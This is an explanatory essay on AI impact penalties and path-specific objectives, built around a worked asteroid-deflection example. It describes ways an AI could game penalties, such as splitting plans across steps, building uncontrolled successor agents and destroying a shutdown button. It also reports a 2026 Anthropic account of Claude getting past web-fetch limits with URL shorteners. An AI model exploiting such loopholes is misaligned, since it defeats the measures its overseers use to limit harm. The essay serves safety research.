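The formulas so far evaluate a whole plan before the AI starts. Many agents instead receive a reward and a penalty after every action, so the penalty depends on assumptions about their other actions. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared three baselines for such agents: the starting state, the inaction baseline, and the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

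The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset. In the conveyor belt test, the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Several versions of the penalty led it to put the vase back under the inaction baseline, but none did under the stepwise baseline. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the stepwise baseline contains an intact vase and the agent has nothing to offset.

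But the same feature lets a protective AI build its control network without penalty. Suppose the penalty for each step is that step's total direct effect, assuming the AI does nothing afterward. In the first step, the AI builds the network. If it then does nothing, the asteroid hits, so T and Y are both 0 with or without the network, and the penalty is 0. In the second step, the AI deflects the asteroid. The network is already in orbit, so it is part of the baseline, and the total direct effect compares two outcomes in which the planet is saved and has a network. Y is 60 in both, so the penalty is again 0, even though the AI has done 40 points of damage.

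| Order of steps | Penalty for first step | Penalty for second step | Total penalty | Resulting Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the network, then deflect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Deflect, then build the network | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The total direct effect fails here because it uses the value of T that results from the plan, and at the first step the assumed plan is to build a network and let the asteroid hit. The controlled direct effect at T = 1 avoids this error because, from the first step, it compares two outcomes in which the planet is saved. The penalty for building the network is therefore |60 − 100| = 40 when the AI builds it, whichever step comes first.

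The same weakness appears with the self-driving car that crashes if it does nothing in a curve. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road, but say that this is hard to define for tasks in general. For the asteroid, the default could be to carry out the clean plan. Y is 100 if the AI only follows the clean plan and 60 if it builds the network first, so building the network is penalized by 40 even under the total direct effect. However, this requires someone to have already worked out a clean plan, in which case the designers could tell the AI to follow it.

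Delayed effects are another problem for the stepwise baseline. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole after that action, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use inaction rollouts, which predict how the world would develop from both the current state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing more. They add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. If the weight falls by 1% per step, permanent damage that begins after 100 steps counts at 37% of its full value, and damage that begins after 500 steps counts at less than 1%. A device with a long timer therefore incurs only a small penalty. Rollouts don't help with the control network, because they also assume that the AI stays idle and the asteroid hits.

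### A baseline fixed at the start

Two years later, Krakovna and several of the same coauthors recommended the opposite choice. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* runs the inaction baseline from the beginning of the task. It supports this with a version of the shopping trip in which the wind knocks over a vase in the house if the agent leaves the front door open. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. A baseline fixed at the start compares the outcome with a world where the agent stayed at home and the vase is whole, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

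If the baseline is fixed at the start, the network plan has a total direct effect of −40 in either order, because the reference world has no network. The AI can also lower the penalty by taking the network down after the rescue, which is the kind of offsetting designers want.

Unwanted offsetting also returns. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* relies on the task reward to keep the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt. A protective AI with a saved reference world has no reason to undo the miss as long as it can still remove its other side effects, but it has a reason to undo everything else it has changed, however long ago. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. Suppose the AI built a power station for its launch site and a town later came to rely on it. The reference world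 contains no power station, so the AI may be able to lower its penalty by tearing the station down.

They suggest a compromise in which the AI chooses all its actions for a limited period at once, and the penalty compares them with inaction from the start of that period. Offsetting can then occur only within the period, where some of it is useful anyway. But if the period is shorter than the mission, the AI can build the network in one period and deflect the asteroid in the next. The period should therefore begin when the AI receives the task and end some time after the asteroid has passed. This seems the best available remedy for splitting, although damage that first appears after the period ends still escapes the penalty.

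An agent can still receive a penalty after every action under a baseline fixed at the start. Naiff and Goel describe a method by Charlie Griffin and others that charges the agent for each change in its distance from the baseline. Leaving out discounting, the penalty for a step is

distance after the step − distance before the step

When these charges are added, the intermediate distances cancel and only the final distance remains. For the network plan, let the distance be the gap in Y between the predicted world and a reference world with the same T. It is 0 after the AI builds the network, because the asteroid is still going to hit, and 40 after the deflection. The charges of 0 and 40 sum to 40 in either order. If the AI later removes the network, it gets the 40 points back. However, this penalty does not count harm that the AI reverses before the end, even if people suffered from it in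 the meantime.

### Successor agents

The AI can also build another agent that acts on its own, instead of leaving a device behind. Armstrong calls this a subagent, and his post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that under a stepwise baseline it completely undermines every impact measure, including the one with billions of variables. At each step, the penalty is measured against what would happen if the original AI did nothing. Once the subagent exists, it keeps working whether or not the original AI acts, so its activities are part of the baseline and the original AI isn't penalized for them.

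Under an inaction baseline fixed at the start, the result depends on what the measure describes. If it describes the state of the world, then according to the same post a successor changes nothing, because the reference world contains neither agent and everything either one does counts as impact. Other measures are indexical, meaning they describe what the agent itself can do. Attainable utility, for example, penalizes an agent for changes in how well it could achieve various other goals. An agent can keep its own abilities constant while building a powerful successor that has none of its restrictions.

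According to Naiff and Goel's summary of Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), an agent can create a successor to bypass a measure that discourages it from gaining abilities, but not one that discourages it from losing them. The successor has to be outside the original agent's control, because otherwise its actions count as the agent's own. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could get the same result by persuading a person to do what it wants, so a ban on building other AIs would not be enough.

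One reply is that rollouts penalize the agent for creating the successor, since the predicted future with a successor differs from the one without. In a comment on the stepwise inaction post, Armstrong gives two reasons why this may not help. First, to make sure that a penalty applies, designers would have to define a subagent, a problem he considers unsolved and perhaps unsolvable. Second, the penalty for creating the successor would have to be larger than the penalties the agent would incur without one, because the agent incurs none after creating it.

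In the asteroid example, an AI could avoid even the initial penalty by leaving the deflection out of the successor's job. If the successor will both deflect the asteroid and build the network, the rollout ends with a saved planet that has a network, and the penalty for creating the successor is 40. If the successor will only build the network and the original AI will deflect the asteroid itself, the rollout ends with an impact, so the penalty for creating the successor is 0. When the original AI then deflects the asteroid, the successor and its network are already in the baseline, so the penalty is 0 again. A baseline fixed at the start gives a penalty of 40 for both arrangements.

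The AI may not need to build a new agent if other AIs already exist. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the risk that many AIs, each with a low impact, have a large impact together. Suppose that forty AIs launch one satellite each, and that the control network works only when all forty are in orbit. If the other thirty-nine AIs do nothing, each satellite has no effect. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. This would make the problem worse if it means that each AI judges its own satellite as though the others were off. Treating the AIs as one agent with one plan gives the full penalty of 40, provided the same people control them all.

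Armstrong and Levinstein call their proposal a patch and would prefer a general proof. They warn that people who keep patching an idea stop once they can't think of more objections, which doesn't show that the idea is safe.

### Deliberate search and accident

Some of these routes can arise without the AI looking for them. People will react to the rescuer even if the AI gives this no thought. A plan is also likely to be split over steps by accident, because the AI must mine materials, build factories and put equipment into orbit while the asteroid is still on course. A penalty based on the stepwise total direct effect does not count any harm from these preparations that an impact would have erased. Similarly, an AI could promise a rocket company exclusive rights after the rescue simply because it needs rockets, and so create an agreement that is triggered by T.

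Selection among ordinary methods requires a search, because an AI that doesn't predict the side effects of each launch date is in effect picking at random. A successor that leaves the deflection to the original AI, or an orbit that brings the asteroid back every ten years, would probably also come from a search for plans with a lower penalty. Fixing the baseline at the start removes most of the accidental cases of splitting, but an AI that searches will look for whatever the new formula misses unless its designers remove the incentive to search.

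Present-day agents already work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. They did not involve a causal exemption, so they are not evidence that agents would find the routes described here.

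## Path-specific objectives: removing the incentive instead of penalizing the effect

Designers can also try to remove the AI's reason to look for loopholes by changing what they reward. A path-specific objective is a training objective that counts only the reward an action earns along selected paths of the causal graph. The agent can still change things along the other paths without penalty, but it gains nothing from doing so. Researchers developed the idea for problems such as recommender systems that manipulate their users' tastes. The published method blocks the path through a sensitive variable. Designers must adapt it for a protective AI, which needs the path through the threat to stay open.

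### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph of a decision problem with three kinds of nodes. A decision node, drawn as a square, represents what the agent chooses. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, represents what the agent tries to maximize. Chance nodes represent everything else. The decision node has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing a decision given what it observes. Adding a policy makes the diagram an ordinary causal model.

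*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable X if it can influence its own utility through X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the agent's utility, the agent has the incentive. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d with

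E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U]

where U(X(d)) is the utility the agent would get if it kept to its optimal policy but X took the value it would have had under d.

A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. Fewer sick students would also help, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it. Even when the path exists, whether there is an incentive depends on the actual numbers, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be.

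Suppose the protective AI's only reward is v if T = 1. The diagram then has the path A → T → U, so the AI has an incentive to control the threat, as its designers intend. No path leads from Y, the state of the world, to U, so the AI has no instrumental control incentive on Y. An ordinary impact penalty adds an arrow from Y to U. Carey points out that the agent then has an incentive to control the penalized variable to keep it near its baseline. Offsetting is one result. The AI that cures cancer has a reason to kill people only because the penalty makes its utility depend on the death rate.

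### Ignoring the effect through a channel

The idea of blocking a path goes back to a 2016 post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, in which Jessica Taylor formalized a suggestion by Chris Olah. They wanted an AI to maximize its reward signal while ignoring any effect through the program that computes the reward, so it would have no reason to rewrite that program.

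Let B be the variable that the AI should ignore. The AI chooses a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. A policy is optimal if no other policy would have higher expected utility when B's distribution is held fixed at the one the original policy produces. The AI therefore treats B's distribution as fixed when it compares actions, even though its own policy determines that distribution.

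In Taylor's example, B is whether someone presses the AI's shutdown button. The AI has four actions:

| Action | Button pressed? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximizer would destroy the button, because 9 is the most it can actually get. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the AI is sure to make ten paperclips, someone will press the button, and with that fixed, the AI would do better to shut down at once. If it is sure to shut down, nobody will press the button, and with that fixed, it would do better to make ten paperclips.

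The only solution is to mix these two actions. If the chance of a press is p, shutting down is worth 10p and making ten paperclips is worth 10(1 − p). Both are worth 5 at p = 1/2, so the AI in effect flips a fair coin. Destroying the button is then worth 4.5 and pressing it 2.5, so the AI does neither. However, its actual utility is always 0, because it makes paperclips exactly when someone is going to press the button and shuts down exactly when nobody is.

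Taylor also tried a ten-step version, in which a human presses the button once the AI has made eight paperclips. If the chance of a press is 50%, a step spent making a paperclip is worth as much as a step spent shut down. One optimal policy therefore makes seven paperclips half the time and ten the other half, so the AI sometimes keeps making paperclips after the human has pressed the button. Taylor looked for other rules that would prevent this but found none that was reflectively stable, meaning that an AI following the rule would have no incentive to replace it.

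In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Armstrong proposed a variant that cuts the arrow from the action to B and gives B fixed probabilities, taken from a second distribution over actions that the AI does not optimize. One reply was that these probabilities may be unrelated to what the AI does. If the second distribution consists of random actions, which would never lead anyone to press the button, the AI will be confident that nobody has pressed it and won't check.

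A later reply describes how the AI could cheat by entering a lottery and pressing the button itself if it loses. The fixed probabilities for B stay the same, but the formula evaluates the action given that the button is unpressed, which implies that the AI won. This is the same error as conditioning on the asteroid having missed. An intervention that sets the button to "unpressed" would not change the lottery's odds.

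### Delicate state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use interventions and extend the idea to agents that act over many steps. They call part of an environment *delicate* if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

A reward may be hard to specify for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank a variable's possible values, or designers may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. The agent may be able to alter the mechanism that enforces the reward. The law may forbid the agent to influence the variable at all, as with the market price of an asset. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

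The method has five steps:

1. Divide the state of the environment into a delicate part Z and a robust part S.
2. In the diagram, delete the arrows through which the agent's present and future actions reach Z.
3. Choose a default action, and predict the values that Z would take if the agent followed it. These are the natural values of Z.
4. Score each possible action by the reward it would earn if Z took its natural values, whatever the action really does to Z.
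5. Train the agent to maximize this score.

With Z(default) for the natural values, the score is

U(a, Z(default))

Apart from a constant, this is the pure direct effect of the action on the agent's utility. In the model the agent optimizes, no path runs from its decision through Z to the utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose the natural values. A *policy baseline* simulates how Z would develop if the agent followed some trustworthy default policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. A *state baseline* uses a rule for how Z tends to develop by itself. A *fixed state* uses Z's current value, which works if the designers can record it and expect it to change little. In every case the imputed value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly,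 or the incentive returns.

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, gives an example of an incentive that a path-specific objective removes. A recommender suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking a post about cats and a 40% chance of clicking one about pandas, but anyone who clicks a panda post becomes fascinated by pandas and clicks all the later ones. Five panda posts earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the designers hold the user's interests at their original values, each panda post has only a 40% chance of a click and the five together score about 0.66, so the recommender shows cats.

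### The barging and recommender experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short way, which runs beside a river. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, or push the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1 | Reward 1 |
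| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10 |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, earning a total of 10. For the path-specific agent, the researchers fixed the delicate state, which is the person's position, at "on the path". In that agent's model, the short way earns nothing even after barging, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

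The researchers then made the agent choose a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each push. The agent adapts to changes in the delicate state but never causes them for its own benefit. The researchers regard this flexibility as an advantage, because an agent that never took the short way would do worse when the person was already in the river.

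The other experiment used a simulated recommender system built by earlier researchers, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more loyal to the platform, and users became more interested in the topics the system showed them. A population of neural networks learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the training procedure copied the best networks over the worst, which rewards networks for making their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, since a platform can fairly earn loyalty through good service.

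They changed the score used to choose which networks to copy, and tried all three kinds of natural value. The fixed state used the users' starting preferences. The policy baseline simulated preferences under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favorite topic grew slightly at every step. Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

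But the simulated users' preferences still drifted, even though the agents had no incentive to change them. The users grew more interested in anything they saw, so even completely random recommendations shifted their preferences somewhat. An accurate recommender shifted them faster because it showed users the same topics more often.

### Stability and impact incentives

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. A single counterexample shows that a system is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem, and they describe stability as an empirical matter of degree.

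Armstrong and Gorman describe how an agent can keep manipulating people after its designers have tried to remove the incentive. In their example, the makers of a mobile game want to sell expensive weapons. The game's AI matches a new player against a much better one who carries a flashy mace, and the new player concludes that the mace is the key to winning. The designers try to stop this by having the AI predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed. But watching the opponent use the mace also teaches the player how to use it. In every match the AI has seen, the ranking and the skill changed together, so the AI may attribute the purchases to skill alone. If it does, it predicts a sale even with the original ranking and keeps choosing the opponent with the mace.

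Some of the researchers who had proposed the construction agreed. An agent without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, and they renamed the concept an *instrumental* control incentive to make this clear. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Carey's thesis calls the wider concept an *impact incentive*. A variable has one if every optimal policy moves it further than some threshold from where a baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the agent benefits from the change. A diagram allows an impact incentive only if the decision affects both the variable and the utility, though not necessarily along the same path. In the asteroid example, a reward for T alone creates no instrumental control incentive on Y, but it does create an impact incentive,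 because every plan that earns the reward moves Y from 0 to at least 60.

Carey also shows that whether an agent has an instrumental control incentive can depend on how the modeler draws the diagram. In Q-learning, a program estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeler treats the whole program as the agent, it has an incentive to control the future state of its environment. The same program, behaving identically, has no such incentive if the modeler treats only the picking step as the agent, because the future state is then a side effect of choosing the highest estimate.

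### A combined design for the asteroid

If designers treated the threat as the delicate variable and applied the published method unchanged, they would impute T = 0. Every plan would then be scored as if the asteroid had struck, so the AI would earn nothing for deflecting it. This is the same problem as the doomed reference world, except that it now affects the reward instead of the penalty.

A protective AI needs the opposite arrangement, in which the designers leave the path A → T → U open and impute what comes afterward. The imputation would be unnecessary if the AI's utility depended only on T, but a real reward seldom does. People may rate the AI's work after the rescue, or the AI may later earn rewards for other tasks.

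Let G be all the reward that the AI gets after the rescue, apart from v. Suppose that the control network would earn it 10 extra units, perhaps because the AI could use it to make its later tasks easier, and that G is otherwise 0. An ordinary AI has the utility vT + G, so it prefers the network plan by 10. In the combined design, the designers replace G with its value in the saved reference world, where the AI stays idle and the asteroid misses anyway:

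score(a) = v × T(a) + G(idle, 1)

The last term is the same for every plan. The AI receives full credit for removing the threat and no credit for anything its method causes later.

| Objective | Idle | Clean plan | Network plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | v | v + 10 |
| Published method, with T as the delicate variable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined design | 0 | v | v |
| Combined design plus penalty | 0 | v | v − 40μ |

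The penalty in the last row is the controlled direct effect at T = 1.

The combined design removes the AI's incentive to use several of the routes through the exempted path. The AI has no reason to sign an agreement that gives it the power grids after the rescue, because it gets no credit for what it could do with them. It also has no reason to pick the one launch in 1,024 that decides an election, so the chance of that result falls back to about 0.1% unless that launch is also the most reliable. An asteroid that returns every ten years brings no extra reward if the designers count the later rescues as part of G. Without a penalty, the AI gains nothing by offsetting, hiding its role or handing the network to a successor.

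The AI still has an incentive to do anything that makes the rescue more likely. Suppose the deflection succeeds with probability 0.990 under the clean plan and 0.999 under the network plan, because the network tracks the asteroid better. The AI then builds the network to gain an extra 0.009v. The network now lies on the path from the plan to T, so the AI has an instrumental control incentive on it.

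Designers could treat the network as delicate too, and compute the chance of success as though it didn't exist. Both plans would then score 0.990v. The barging agent learned to leave the person alone in the same way, since the person's position was also a means to its goal. But a rescue needs rockets, fuel and the cooperation of many people, and no plan would succeed if the designers treated all of these as absent. They have to decide which means the AI may seek for the rescue.

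### Large effects that nobody intends

The combined design gives the clean plan and the network plan the same score, so it offers no protection if the AI has some trivial reason to build the network. Suppose one rocket fuel raises the chance of success from 0.990 to 0.991 but poisons a coastline and lowers Y by 30. The AI uses that fuel because it has no incentive to protect the coast, even though it has no incentive to harm it either. With a penalty, it would choose the other fuel for any μ above v/30,000.

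A rescued planet is also unlikely to be stable, because a mission on this scale changes prices, jobs and elections even if the AI isn't trying to influence them. In the recommender experiment, users' tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. Similarly, a country's politics would probably shift even if the AI chose launch sites at random.

Adding the penalty makes the AI prefer the clean plan again, as the last row of the table shows. But it also restores the arrow from Y to the utility, so the AI again has an incentive to control the state of the world, and therefore to look for effects that the penalty doesn't count.

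Designers could limit this by using each method for the variables it suits. Carey recommends a path-specific objective when designers worry that the agent will manipulate a variable on purpose but can accept some drift from other causes. An impact measure suits cases where they have a clear idea of how the variable should behave and want to prevent any departure from it. For the asteroid, they could penalize poisoned coastlines, deaths and equipment left in orbit, and impute votes, market prices and people's beliefs.

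Deciding whether the penalty should count people's beliefs involves a tradeoff. A penalty that counts people's reactions to the rescuer gives the AI a reason to hide its role, but also a reason to keep people from depending on it. If the designers compute the penalty with beliefs held at their values in the reference world, it gives the AI no reason to deceive the public, but also no reason to prevent dependence.

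The barging agent's flexibility also looks less attractive here. An AI that acquired a control network by accident would treat it as part of the situation and use it, just as the agent took the shorter route once the person was in the river. If the designers don't want that, they need a penalty or a direct instruction to dismantle the network.

### Approval instead of later rewards

A more recent proposal, *MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025), blocks paths without requiring anyone to name the delicate variables. Short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it is meant to reduce multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses several actions to earn reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Training gives the agent no credit for rewards that arrive after its current step. Instead, an overseer looks ahead and judges how useful the step seems. The agent therefore has no reason to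 prepare a later exploit unless the overseer approves of the preparation. The test environments involve software development, loan applications and simple grid worlds.

In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path that runs from an action through later steps to the utility. A protective AI trained this way would earn approval for planning the launch well, but nothing more when the threat eventually missed. It would gain nothing from having a network in orbit after the rescue, even if nobody had thought of networks beforehand. It would also gain nothing from a network that made the rescue more reliable, unless the overseers approved of building it.

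This moves the difficulty to the overseers, who have to recognize a good step years before its results are known. They may approve a payload whose purpose they don't understand, or reject the only workable plan because they can't see why it would work. The combined design doesn't reject such a plan, because it rewards any method that removes the threat, but that also means it accepts methods that nobody would have approved.

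### Intention

Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as creating an agent that does not *intend* to affect the delicate state. They rely on a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Carey restates it in terms of causal influence diagrams. Suppose an agent chose plan a over a worse plan b. We ask whether b would have been at least as good if certain variables had been guaranteed to turn out as they do under a:

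E[U(b, Z(a))] ≥ E[U(a)]

If so, and if no smaller set of variables would do, then the agent chose a in order to influence the variables in Z.

The ordinary AI prefers the network plan, worth v + 10, to the clean plan, worth v. If the later reward G were guaranteed to be 10, the clean plan would also be worth v + 10. The AI therefore chose the network over the clean plan to get the later reward, not to stop the asteroid, since both plans do that. If we instead compare the network plan with idling, the smallest set of variables that closes the gap contains both T and G, so the AI intended both.

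Carey adds a reverse test of whether the chosen plan would have been as bad as the alternative if it hadn't influenced the variable. With G held at 0, the network plan is worth only v, the same as the clean plan, so the AI also intended to affect G by this test. Both tests require the same kind of path that an instrumental control incentive requires. In the combined design, the network plan no longer beats the clean plan, so the AI can't have chosen it for the sake of the later reward.

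The harm to the people under the network doesn't count as intended in any of these comparisons, because Y has no effect on the AI's utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separate blameworthiness from intention, so an agent can be blameworthy for harm it did not intend. A path-specific objective deals only with intention, whereas an impact penalty also applies to unintended harm.

### Harm from the good itself and harm from the means

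The philosopher Frances Kamm draws a line closer to the causal exemption, because it depends on what causes a harm rather than what the agent intends. She developed it partly in response to the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm 2013) begins with act consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. They would rank the asteroid plans by their final values of 100, 60 and 0, regardless of the causal paths.

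One chapter of Kamm's *Intricate Ethics* (2007) concerns what she calls "the greater good working itself out". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book sets out the resulting principle, the Doctrine of Productive Purity. Under this doctrine, a greater good can justify an evil that its own components cause, but it cannot justify an otherwise unjustified evil as a necessary step toward producing that good.

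Suppose evacuated people return home after the asteroid misses, and a disease spreads among the returning crowds. Their survival is the greater good, and the disease spreads because they go on with their lives. Kamm's principle allows a rescuer to accept this harm. A penalty with a saved reference world also exempts it, because the disease would also spread if the asteroid missed while the AI stayed idle.

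The control network is different because the AI's equipment, rather than the people's survival, causes the harm. Kamm's distinction therefore gives a reason to count the disputed 40 points against the AI's means, as the total direct effect does.

Kamm also holds that harm can be permissible when it comes from the *noncausal flip side* of a good. The trolley's turning away from the five and their becoming safe from it are the same event under two descriptions, rather than cause and effect, so harm that the turned trolley does can be permissible. Likewise, an asteroid's taking a new path is the flip side of its missing the Earth. If the new path took it into a crewed base on the Moon, the loss of the base would come from that flip side, and a penalty in which T records the asteroid's path would exempt the loss as well.

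Critics object that the distinction can depend on details that don't seem to matter. Suppose that bombing an arms factory will kill people who live nearby. Under one version of Kamm's principle, the bombing is wrong if flying pieces of the bomb kill them, but may be permissible if flying pieces of the factory do. Similarly, a penalty that lets T record the paths of the asteroid and its fragments counts the deaths if wreckage from the AI's spacecraft falls on a town, but exempts them if a piece of the asteroid does. An AI that had to choose between the two would have a reason to let the piece of asteroid fall, even if it killed more people.

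## Whether the penalty can be computed

A penalty with a saved reference world needs a value for Y(idle, 1), the state of the planet if the AI does nothing and the asteroid misses anyway. Nobody will observe that value, because the asteroid hits whenever the AI stays idle. The value has to come from a model, and very different models can fit all the observations.

Suppose the only evidence is that Y is 0 after idling and 60 after the network plan. Y = 100T − 40NT and Y = 60T both fit these observations. Under the first equation, a saved planet without the network would score 100, so the penalty for the network plan is 40. Under the second, it would score 60, so the penalty is 0. Carrying out the clean plan would rule out Y = 60T, but it would not show whether the clean plan has side effects, because there would still be no saved planet with an idle AI to compare it with.

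Designers do have indirect evidence, since forecasters can extrapolate from the centuries Earth has gone without a catastrophic impact. That probably gives a fair estimate of population or food production. It is less informative about a planet that has spent years evacuating coasts and preparing for an impact that doesn't come.

### What ideal experiments could measure

If researchers had many copies of the threatened Earth and could set any variable on each, they could measure Y(idle, 1) by leaving the AI idle and deflecting the asteroid some other way. This would give them the controlled direct effect at T = 1.

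If the rescue might fail, the total direct effect still could not be computed, because its reference world is Y(idle, T(a)). On any one copy of the planet, researchers can observe either whether the plan works or how the planet fares while the AI idles, but not both. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* concludes that no data, experimental or otherwise, carry information about the distribution of a nested counterfactual that combines two different plans.

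For example, suppose the plan works on half of the copies, and half of all copies have a hidden weakness that lowers their score from 100 to 60 after a miss with the AI idle. If the plan works only on the copies without the weakness, the average of Y(idle, T(a)) is 50. If it works only on the copies with the weakness, the average is 30. In either case, experiments show a success rate of 50% and an average Y(idle, 1) of 80.

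Researchers usually get past this by assuming *cross-world independence*. Here that means that whether the plan would work on a planet is unrelated to how the planet would fare with the AI idle. The reference value is then

E[Y(idle, T(a))] = Σ_t E(Y | idle, T = t) × P(T = t | a)

which is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40 in the example. Structural equations with independent background factors build this assumption in, although no randomized experiment can verify it. The formula also leads back to the missing data, since E(Y | idle, T = 1) is an average over cases that never happen.

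### The recanting witness

Cross-world independence can fail when a plan changes something that affects both the threat and the rest of the world. Let L be the AI's control over launch sites. The AI needs the sites to deflect the asteroid, which gives the arrow L → T. Whoever controls the sites also decides which satellites go up, which gives the arrow L → Y. The exempted path is now A → L → T → Y.

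In the reference world, T has to respond to the value L takes under the plan, while Y responds directly to the value L would take under idling. L must therefore have two values in the same world, one for each path. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) named such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

They call an effect identifiable if the results of every possible experiment would determine its value. They proved that a path-specific effect is not identifiable if the graph contains a variable R, other than the action itself, with all of these:

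- a selected path from the action to R
- a selected path from R to the outcome
- an unselected path from R to the outcome

If there is no such variable, experiments are enough, provided that no two variables share a hidden common cause.

Farquhar and colleagues cite this result but reverse it, writing that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. This looks like a slip, because they then name such a variable in their own diagram. Their conclusion, that experiments cannot identify their path-specific effects beyond a single time step, agrees with the correct criterion.

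A medical example from Avin and colleagues shows that whether an effect is identifiable depends on the details of the graph. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know AZT's effect on survival with antibiotic use held at what it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness and the effect is not identifiable. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identifiable, because headaches in this model affect survival only through painkiller use.

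Avin and colleagues also show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action A. The penalty is therefore identifiable only if the effects to exempt and the effects to count separate at A, rather than after both have passed through L.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

An example proves the point. Let every variable be 0 or 1, where A = 0 means the AI idles and A = 1 means it acts, and let a fair coin flip U be the only background factor. In the plain model, L equals U whatever the AI does. In the reversed model, L equals U if the AI idles and 1 − U if it acts. In both models, T = L, and Y is 1 exactly when L and T differ.

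| What the researcher does | Y in the plain model | Y in the reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| Sets A, or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sets L | 0 | 0 |
| Sets T | 1 half the time | 1 half the time |
| Sets L and T | 1 if they differ | 1 if they differ |
| Sends A's influence only through T | 0 | 1 |

Setting A as well does not change the middle three rows. The last row is the path-specific calculation, which no experiment can carry out. Suppose the coin gives U = 1. In the plain model, L is 1 under either plan, so T is also 1. Y is 0 because its two inputs, T and L, are equal. In the reversed model, T receives the value L has under acting, so T is 0. Y receives this T, but its direct input from L is the value L has under idling, which is 1. The two inputs differ, so Y is 1.

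In all the models, L is a fair coin flip whether or not the AI acts. The models differ on whether a given planet would get the same L either way, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same planet.

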